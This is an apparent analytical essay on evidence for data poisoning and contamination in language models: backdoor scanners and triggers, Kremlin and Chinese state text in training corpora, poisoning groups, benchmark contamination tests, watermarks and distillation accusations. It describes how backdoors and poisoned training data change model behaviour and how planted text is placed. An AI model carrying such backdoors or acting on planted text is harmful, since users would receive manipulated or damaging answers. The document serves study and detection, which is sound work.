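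Crude fine-tuning may also make backdoors easier to notice than a careful attacker's would be. In ToxScreen, scores on a truthfulness test moved by up to 10 percentage points compared with the clean controls, and many models became easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anybody would deploy such damaged models. They also tried training models to behave exactly like the original whenever the trigger was absent. This mostly failed for backdoors that stop a model refusing, and it ruined one of the four models. It often worked for backdoors that produce negative answers. Excluding the ruined model, those answers appeared about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it.

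### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

Suppose a developer scans its model, finds nothing, and offers this as proof that nobody poisoned it. How much the result is worth depends on how often the scanner misses the kind of backdoor in question. If m is that miss rate, π is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, and the scanner never raises false alarms, then

chance of a backdoor after a clean scan = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

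Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 models (12%) whose backdoor produces a fixed response. If a model had a 10% chance of containing that kind of backdoor before the scan, a clean result would reduce the chance to 1.3%. The scanner might miss 90% of backdoors that respond to a topic when the model has memorised little of the poisoned data, and a clean result would then reduce the same 10% chance only to 9.1%. The 90% is an invented figure, because nobody has measured the miss rate for most kinds of backdoor, and an investigator rarely knows which kind to expect.

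The look-up method fails in the same way if the trigger isn't among the candidates. The Elon Musk backdoor has no special phrase, and Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest in their collection. A tester who didn't already suspect that Musk was the target would have no reason to ask about him. A clean scan is therefore worth reporting only with a list of the behaviours and triggers the tester tried.

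### Bad behaviour without a trigger

The chatbot in Tarn's complaint gives the figure of 41 newton-metres to anyone who asks, so there is no backdoor trigger to recover. Most public accusations of poisoning probably also concern behaviour that a model shows openly, since that is what people notice.

Such behaviour is much harder to attribute to an attacker, because it has many innocent explanations. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause it. After Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on clean, everyday examples, it gave harmful answers to 11.4% of harmful requests. Two other models given the same kind of training did so about 1% of the time or less. In ToxScreen, the typical random token got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with more than half of the harmful requests in one test. That model did contain a backdoor, but the random tokens were unrelated to the planted phrase, so it would have been wrong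 to identify one of them as a secret trigger because it worked.

A developer may also have added the behaviour openly or for its own purposes, such as political censorship or fingerprinting. In fingerprinting, the developer trains a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase so that it can recognise copies of the model. These triggers work just like a malicious backdoor, and Microsoft says its scanner may miss them.

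A trigger makes deliberate poisoning more plausible when it is specific, does nothing in a comparable clean model, and produces a response that a model would be unlikely to learn from ordinary training text. A meaningless string that makes a model insert security flaws would qualify. The figure of 41 doesn't, because the chatbot could have learned it from a single web page written in good faith.

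## Have outside groups planted text in training data, and did it work?

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, launched in April 2022 and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza (2025) reports that the network writes nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources. Several groups of researchers believe that it publishes for AI models more than for people, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". To show that the tactic has corrupted a model, they would have to establish the same four things as Tarn Valve's lawyers: that the text was in the training corpus, that the model retained it, that it influenced the model's answers, and that whoever planted it intended this.

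### One answer in three, or one in twenty

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, report that the chatbots repeated those claims in 33% of their answers. The chatbots could have found Pravda's pages by searching the web, although the word "infected" in the title suggests that the text had got into the models themselves. NewsGuard's own description of the tactic, which Meduza quotes, refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza wrote in its headline that the network had flooded their training data.

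A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 questions about Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern:

13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 instances = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, cited a Pravda website, and four of those used the citation to support a false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

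Alyukov and colleagues think NewsGuard's figure is too high. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted answers that called a claim disinformation together with answers that endorsed it.

Their own figure also depends heavily on which questions they asked. Asking each question 32 times shows how much a chatbot's answers vary, but not how it would respond to other questions. One more question that every chatbot got wrong every time would have raised the rate from 5% to about 12%.

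### Gaps in the news

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of "data voids", topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Their questions included five from NewsGuard, three about famous falsehoods that the press had already debunked, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the citations, the questions about details found only in Pravda produced the other 20, and the famous falsehoods produced none. The researchers reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda would have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

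This is a good explanation of when Pravda's pages appear, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Planted text is most likely to influence an answer when few documents contradict it, so a propagandist would benefit from filling these gaps. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could do this, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. However, a network that automatically translates everything will fill many gaps without targeting them.

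Later audits used many more questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, wrote software that generates questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers (*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, 2026). GDI, in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about topics with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies at a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

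| Audit | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Pravda's false claims | Repeated a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin disinformation, mostly obscure | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | Agreed with the narrative | Under 10% |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeated a contested or false claim from a Kremlin-aligned site | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
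| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The audits counted different things, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of questions clearly matters a great deal. GDI's 70% is about what we would expect if the data-void explanation is right, and it is little evidence of what an ordinary user would see. For ordinary questions about Ukraine, Greene and Shapiro found even less agreement with Kremlin narratives than the figure in the table shows.

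The data-void explanation could be right about the Pravda network and wrong about Russian state sources in general. In the Latvian results, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which seems to contradict the explanation. But most of those sources were openly Russian state media and institutions, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations. State media cover every major event, so a search in Russian will find them even when there is plenty of other coverage.

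### What a chatbot audit can't show

When a chatbot cites a page, it has usually just looked that page up. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July that Gemini and other models were citing a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. This is a retrieval failure and need not involve training. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also attribute most of what they found to retrieval. Citations of hostile sources did not increase before the election, although an increase would be expected if a campaign had been targeting it.

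A chatbot may have retrieved a web page before giving a false answer, even if it cites no source. ISD, a disinformation research organisation, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the war. It concluded that outsiders have too little access to data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

An auditor could better tell whether the false answers come from web search or training by asking the same questions again with search turned off. This test would work only if the false claim first appeared before the model's training ended. If the false answers disappeared, web search would be the likely cause. If they remained, the model probably learned the claim in training, although it might have learned it from the Russian outlets that Pravda copies.

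Pravda's clumsy translations might help to distinguish the two. One of its English headlines from February 2025 begins "Tsrushnik's confession", where "Tsrushnik" is a transliteration of Russian slang for a CIA officer. A model that used such a word in English without web access would probably have learned it from a machine translation like Pravda's. The word would be an unplanned marker, like the hashes in BLOOM's corpus, but it wasn't drawn at random, so it wouldn't give the same statistical guarantee.

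### Pravda in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, looks beyond retrieval to training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the main English-language Pravda site and found about 40,000 pages archived by November 2025, compared with 37 articles a year earlier.

Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages. Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages had been in a single release, they would have made up only 0.002% of it, and developers' filters would have removed some of them. But Pravda's share of the pages about an obscure claim could still be large.

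DFRLab writes that LLM training data "has already been compromised". For Pravda, its evidence covers only the archive. DFRLab tested for memorised propaganda with a prefix probe, which gave the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles appeared, so this test could not work for Pravda. DFRLab knew of no newer raw model that was large enough.

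It therefore tried older propaganda, with mixed results:

- **RT**, the Russian state broadcaster, published an article in January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word.
- **Doppelgänger**, a covert Russian campaign, ran a news site of which Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages in 2023. Llama reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried.
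- **Glassbridge**, a network of Chinese public relations firms, publishes state media under other names. Its articles load only when a browser runs the page's code, so Common Crawl had saved empty pages, much as it misses advertisements. Its sites also carry press releases that load normally, and Llama reproduced one about a Chinese state television documentary almost verbatim.

The RT result is good evidence that Llama had memorised the article, but it doesn't show which website Meta's copy came from. DFRLab also did not test whether the article changed what Llama tells people about biological laboratories. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee a place in the training data. That is true, but Llama could also have trained on the pages without memorising them.

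DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda network intends to influence AI models. It points out that the site gives crawlers a complete list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect, but websites commonly publish such lists to attract search engines. NewsGuard has more direct evidence of intent, quoting John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan was openly recommending the tactic, but his remark doesn't establish what the people behind the Pravda websites intended.

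### Chinese state media in a training corpus

The strongest evidence that political text has reached training corpora and affected models comes from a study of China, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). The researchers collected what they call state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles that they attribute to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

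They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset that its makers built from Common Crawl. It contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. For each pair of documents, they measured how many five-word sequences the two had in common. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second)

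Two articles counted as a match if they scored 0.2 or above. For example, two 504-word articles each contain 500 five-word sequences, so they would match if they shared 100 of them, which could come from a single copied passage of 104 words. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

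About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues report that matching documents are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is somewhat unfair because they identified state text by its wording but Wikipedia text by its web address, which misses Wikipedia copies on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording as well, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

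Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Some were on the websites of manufacturers and a biotech company. Most shared some passages with an article rather than reprinting all of it, since official phrases circulate widely on the Chinese internet. A search by web address, like DFRLab's for Pravda, would have missed most of this text. DFRLab's count could therefore greatly understate how much of Pravda's wording is in Common Crawl. But a search for the wording would also find the Russian outlets that Pravda copies, and would not show which source a developer had used.

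### Finishing the Party's sentences

Waight and colleagues tested commercial models with a prefix probe. They used statistical software to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were most typical of state-coordinated media, and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one:

distance = characters to add, delete or replace / length of the longer text

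A phrase counted as memorised if the distance was below 0.4. Three Claude and GPT models from 2024 and two older GPT models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as the ordinary ones.

The comparison set is demanding because it includes stock notices that appear all over the web, such as the disclaimer that an article represents only its author's views. Waight and colleagues also estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. So the models had probably seen a good deal of this official language.

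However, the test is lenient. One of the phrases lists the Party's guiding doctrines and breaks off just after Xi Jinping's name. The model completed the official title of his doctrine, then diverged from the original. The distance was 0.35, so this counted as memorised, but a model could have learned that title from an encyclopedia. A second test provides better evidence. It used three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models completed some of these too.

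### Did the text change the models?

To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues took copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and trained each further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of other web pages. They then gave all the copies the same English post-training and asked each one questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model without the extra Chinese text.

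After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described China as a democracy.

This is causal evidence, because the researchers controlled the text each copy was trained on. The 80% should be compared with the results for the other two kinds of text rather than with 50%, because those also made the answers more favourable. Some of the change therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with unscripted state news on similar subjects. The 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

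The experiment exaggerates what would happen in a commercial model. The scripted articles made up all of the extra training and came at the end of pretraining, so there was less later training to weaken their effect. In a real corpus, they would be a small part of the Chinese text, which is itself a small part of the whole. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

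Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so the researchers looked for a pattern the text ought to produce. A model tends to rely more on Chinese sources when someone writes to it in Chinese. If state media had influenced it, its answers about Chinese politics should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked.

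This part of the evidence is correlational. The control questions rule out a generally warmer tone in Chinese answers, but Chinese writers might praise their country without following a script, and developers might train their models differently in different languages.

To test the first of those explanations, ordinary patriotism, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries, such as Norway and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Models gave more favourable answers about a country in its own language than in English mainly where the press was less free, whereas patriotism should have that effect regardless of press freedom. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages differed little, and some models' answers were slightly less favourable in the local language. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and may differ in how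 much text they have online, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of state media either.

Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains their results as a whole. That seems right, but their causal experiment used a small open model, and the evidence for commercial models consists of memorised phrases and differences between languages. Nobody has measured how much a commercial model's answers would change if its developer removed the state-coordinated text.

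### The same tests on newer models

The audits in the *Nature* paper date from 2023 to early 2025, so the team repeated several of them on newer models. The team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. The less press freedom a country had, the more strongly current models tended to favour its government in the local language. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation.

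*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, gives phrase test results for ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The newer models completed many more phrases than the older models, but they still completed state phrases more often than ordinary phrases.

Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The original method compared only the start of the model's answer with the missing words. The new one looks for the best match anywhere in the answer, because newer models often add comments first. The team applied this rule to both generations, but limited the older models' answers to 64 tokens and allowed the newer models 256, which gave the newer models more chances to match by accident. The newer models were also given an extra instruction to continue the text directly. Larger models generally memorise more, so a real increase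 is likely, but these rates don't reliably show its size. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is more reliable, because both were tested under the same conditions.

### Propaganda for people

Chinese officials wrote the scripts to change human readers' opinions, so the scripts are not evidence of data poisoning. The scripted newspaper articles date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Waight and colleagues describe the influence on models so far as probably unintentional, and write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models.

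In Tarn's terms, this is like a distributor posting the service manual so that mechanics can read it. An effect on the model would not show that the distributor intended that effect.

Motives could change now that people know the effect exists. Waight and colleagues warn that governments have good reason to start writing for models, and that state media are well placed to do so because they rarely charge readers. Text written for models might look exactly like what state media published before.

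### Groups that announce their intentions

Some opponents of AI openly describe what they do as poisoning, but it remains unclear whether they have affected any model's training.

Poison Fountain began in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the project gives website owners links to poisoned data, and that the owners can hide these links in their pages for AI crawlers to find. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's aim, according to its website, is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told *The Register* that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

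Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many websites would take part, or whether developers could easily filter the data out. Announcing the project also told developers what to look for. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the poison's share of the corpus, so the project would also need a great deal of text. A million pages of bad code would make up 0.05% of one monthly release of Common Crawl, before any filtering. They would be a larger share of the code in that release, but public code already contains many mistakes.

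The project also promises a "practically endless stream" of data. If each piece of code in it is different, duplicate filters would have trouble removing it, but a model would also be unlikely to memorise any particular piece. That would make it hard for the project to show that a developer had used its data.

The Reddit group r/poison started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews describes it as a community for discussing data poisoning, and reports that such groups spread false stories written to look like ordinary people's experiences. As an example of their success, AdNews reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Benchmark.pl's *AI dało się nabrać. Fake z Reddita "uśmiercił" Trumpa* (2026) traces the false report of his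 death to a Reddit discussion.

A search summary relies on pages the search engine has just found, so the prank needed only one thread that ranked well. The prank is decent evidence that a small group can mislead an AI product for a while, but it doesn't support the word "lobotomising", which implies lasting damage to a model. The error should go away once the search engine stops using the thread.

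The group's stories might still enter a training corpus later, where they could serve as markers, like the fictitious facts an owner might plant. Someone could test a model trained after July 2026 by switching off web search and asking how Trump died. If it answered "rabies", it would very probably have learned that from the prank. News reports have repeated the story too, but a model that had learned it from them would be more likely to call it a hoax.

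## Was data added on purpose to improve a model?

Developers are sometimes accused of adding text to their own training data to improve a model. A developer might train on a benchmark's questions, which makes the model look more capable than it is. It might also train on the answers of a competitor's model, which researchers call distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is about copying someone else's model without permission.

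Benchmark questions and chatbot answers are common on the web, so any large crawl will collect some of both. A test can therefore show that a model was trained on such text without showing that anyone added it on purpose.

### Does the model prefer the published order?

Many benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order. A model should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders unless it was trained on the file, in which case it may have learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses this to test for training on a benchmark. The tester computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in many random shuffles, then calculates p by the earlier formula, with the shuffles as controls.

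A file of three questions has six orders, so the published one would rank first by luck one time in six. If a tester makes 999 shuffles of a 1,000-question file and four score at least as high as the published order, p is (1 + 4) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%. As with a canary, the guarantee comes from randomness. It doesn't matter how easy or familiar the questions are, because every shuffle contains the same ones.

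Scoring a whole file a thousand times is slow, and p can never fall below 1/1,000. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into pieces and compute, for each piece,

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average of s is above zero. If 50 pieces have an average s of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2, t is 0.8 / (2/√50), or about 2.8, and p is about 0.3%.

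To measure the test's power, the researchers planted benchmarks in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The test detected benchmarks that appeared ten or more times but missed those that appeared once. The researchers also ran it on several well-known open models, including Llama 2, and found little sign of widespread contamination.

The test is invalid if the questions are in a meaningful order, because a model might assign a higher probability to questions sorted by topic or difficulty even if it wasn't trained on the file. The test is also poor at detecting deliberate training on a benchmark. A developer doing this would probably turn the benchmark into separate question-and-answer examples and shuffle them, as is normal in post-training, so the model would be trained on every answer but not on the published order. A positive result is strong evidence that the file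 was in the corpus, most likely because a crawler picked it up, but a negative result doesn't rule out cheating.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones on features such as the number of steps. Accuracy dropped by up to 8% for some models, but very little for the leading models of the time.

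Small gaps mean nothing. GSM8k has 1,319 test questions, so for a model that gets 80% right on both sets, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,205) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

and a gap of up to about three points could easily be chance.

A larger gap can still have an innocent explanation. GSM8k comes with about 7,500 practice problems published for training, and a developer who used only those could produce a model that is better at GSM8k's style of problem than at arithmetic in general. But in the Scale AI study, models that gave GSM8k's questions a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which supports the explanation that some models were trained on the test questions.

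The main weakness of comparing scores on old and new questions is that the new ones may be harder, in which case every model will do worse on them. Comparing models helps, since a model that wasn't trained on the old questions should show the same drop from difficulty, but only if harder questions lower every model's score equally. If a model gets 97% right on both sets, both may simply be easy for it.

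*MathArena* (Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competition problems as soon as they are released, which avoids the need to write new questions. Human contestants took the same competitions, so their scores give an independent measure of how hard each year was. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers found strong signs of contamination in models' scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. The human comparison is a real improvement, although problems that are hard for teenagers are not always hard for models. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so one model's deviation is weak evidence, but many models deviated in the same direction, which is stronger evidence.

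### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each task, a model reads a report of a real bug and has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. Developers used it as a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that they stop reporting scores on it.

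OpenAI first became suspicious of its own model when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows it recalling that Django, the software the task involved, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the human-written fix and 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach between turns. A second model rated how much they reproduced, and for the strongest cases another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models reproduced details of some tasks.

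The published examples vary in strength. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned the changed line of code and its line numbers. GPT-5.2 produced the two new lines of a fix from a short hint. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines slightly too early in the function. Claude reproduced several lines of code and the comment above them word for word, but the fix deleted those lines. They would have been in any older copy of the project, so Claude could have reproduced them without having been trained on the fix.

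The same problem affects the whole investigation, because the fixes are part of the projects' public code. Training on Django's code exposes a model to the answers to the Django tasks, even if its developer removed every copy of the benchmark. OpenAI attributes the contamination to the code being public and accuses no developer of cheating. It doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks its probe found to be contaminated. The evidence supports its claim that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but doesn't suggest that anyone added it to raise a score.

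OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that reject correct repairs:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 tasks, and 82 / 500 ≈ 16%

If nobody could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%. A much higher score would be reason to suspect contamination but wouldn't prove it, because a model might guess what some of the flawed tests require.

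OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing found fewer and milder cases there, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, now labels the older set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

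The two benchmarks also show why difficulty matters when comparing old questions with new ones. In August 2025, the best models scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. When SWE-Bench Pro appeared soon afterwards, the best score on its public tasks was 23.3%. That gap was not proof of massive contamination, because the new tasks were longer by design and many of them were broken. Eight months later, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%.

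### The accusation against Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 with impressive benchmark results, but many users found them disappointing. An anonymous writer on a Chinese-language forum then accused Meta of cheating, alleging that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the post-training data. The writer claimed to have resigned from Meta over it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that the claim was "simply not true" and blamed the uneven quality on software that still needed adjusting.

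The post included no supporting documents, so its value as evidence depended on how much readers trusted an unknown writer. The poor results that users reported fit the accusation, but they also fit Al-Dahle's explanation, and models often do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

A better-documented complaint concerned LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a second-place ranking there that it had earned with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The released version later ranked 32nd. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

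That is an admission of selective reporting, not of training on test questions, and LMArena has no fixed set of questions to train on. The admission makes the developer's other claims less credible, but it isn't evidence of what was in the training data. Anyone can download Llama 4's weights and run the order test on the model. But if the forum post was accurate, the questions were added during post-training, where the order test is least likely to detect them.

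### Recognising a model by the order of its training

Tests of whether a developer copied a rival's model can also use a random order, in this case the order of the original model's training data, which developers normally shuffle. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models' tendency to memorise recent training text better than older text. If a suspect model also assigns higher probability to texts from later in the original's training, its developer probably built it from the original.

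The original developer takes a large sample of its training texts and computes

ρ = rank correlation between [log p under the suspect − log p under a reference model] and position in the training order

If the suspect has no connection with the original training run, ρ should be close to zero, and the p-value follows from

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

where n is the number of texts. A tiny correlation is enough when n is large. With 100,000 texts and a ρ of only 0.02, t is about 6.3, and the chance of this happening by luck is below one in a billion. This matters because the effect may be slight. Banaei and colleagues found that early and late documents had left similar traces by the end of the training stage they studied.

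Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. They also compared two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text. The second showed practically no correlation with the first one's training order. Simpler methods that compare what two models write can fail here, because models trained on similar data may resemble each other more than a model resembles its own fine-tuned copy.

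The guarantee holds only if the suspect model's developer had no other access to the training order. If the original developer published its data in training order and someone trained a new model on it in that order, the test could flag the new model even though its developer had copied no weights.

Distillation is also a harder case than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model inherits whatever trace the order left in the original's weights, while a distilled model starts from other weights and learns from the original only through its answers. A positive result would still be good evidence of a connection, but the test's success with fine-tuned models doesn't show how often it would detect distillation.

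A second version of the test examines text and doesn't need the suspect model. Starting from a late checkpoint, the original developer repeats the last part of training, perhaps 1%, several times, shuffling the data each time. The developer then checks whether the disputed text is more probable under the real model than under these near-copies. A few hundred tokens can be enough. If a rival's training data leaked, this test could show that particular passages came from the original model, which is closer to the evidence needed to support an accusation of distillation.

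### Traces of a watermark

A developer can also mark its model's answers in advance with the kind of watermark described earlier. The model slightly favours words from one of two secret lists, usually called the green list. The lists change with the preceding words, so readers don't notice the preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) describes how to detect this preference in a model trained on such answers.

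To test a suspect model, the developer has it produce or predict N tokens and counts how many are green. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, an innocent model should choose about γN green tokens, and

z = (green tokens − γN) / √(N × γ × (1 − γ))

measures how far the suspect is from that. Say half of the vocabulary is green and the suspect chooses green 52% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens z is about 1.3, which is unremarkable. Over 10,000 tokens it is 4, which an innocent model would reach about three times in 100,000. The tester has to count each combination of words only once, because a stock phrase that happens to be green would otherwise add to the score every time it appeared.

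Sander and colleagues had access to the suspect model's weights and detected fine-tuning on watermarked answers, at the 5% share mentioned earlier, with p below one in 100,000. But people often paste chatbot answers into websites. If a popular chatbot watermarked everything it wrote, later models would pick up some of the mark from ordinary web pages. A positive result therefore shows that the answers were in the training data, but not that the developer collected them on purpose. The same objection applies when a model calls itself ChatGPT or Claude. That is also weaker evidence than a watermark, because the web is full of text about both.

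### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic and consists of account records, not tests on the suspects' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

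Anthropic identified the companies mainly from internet addresses and the metadata attached to requests. It reports that the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it also used metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, those accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

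Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September and extended the accusation to seven laboratories. It gives figures for five of them, over periods of different lengths. The last column shows each total divided by the number of days in its period.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
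| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Exchanges with Claude do not always become training examples. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of the traffic Anthropic traced to it over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. If so, a customer who noticed that Moonshot's Kimi wrote like Claude may have been reading Claude's replies, in which case the resemblance would not be evidence of how Moonshot had trained Kimi.

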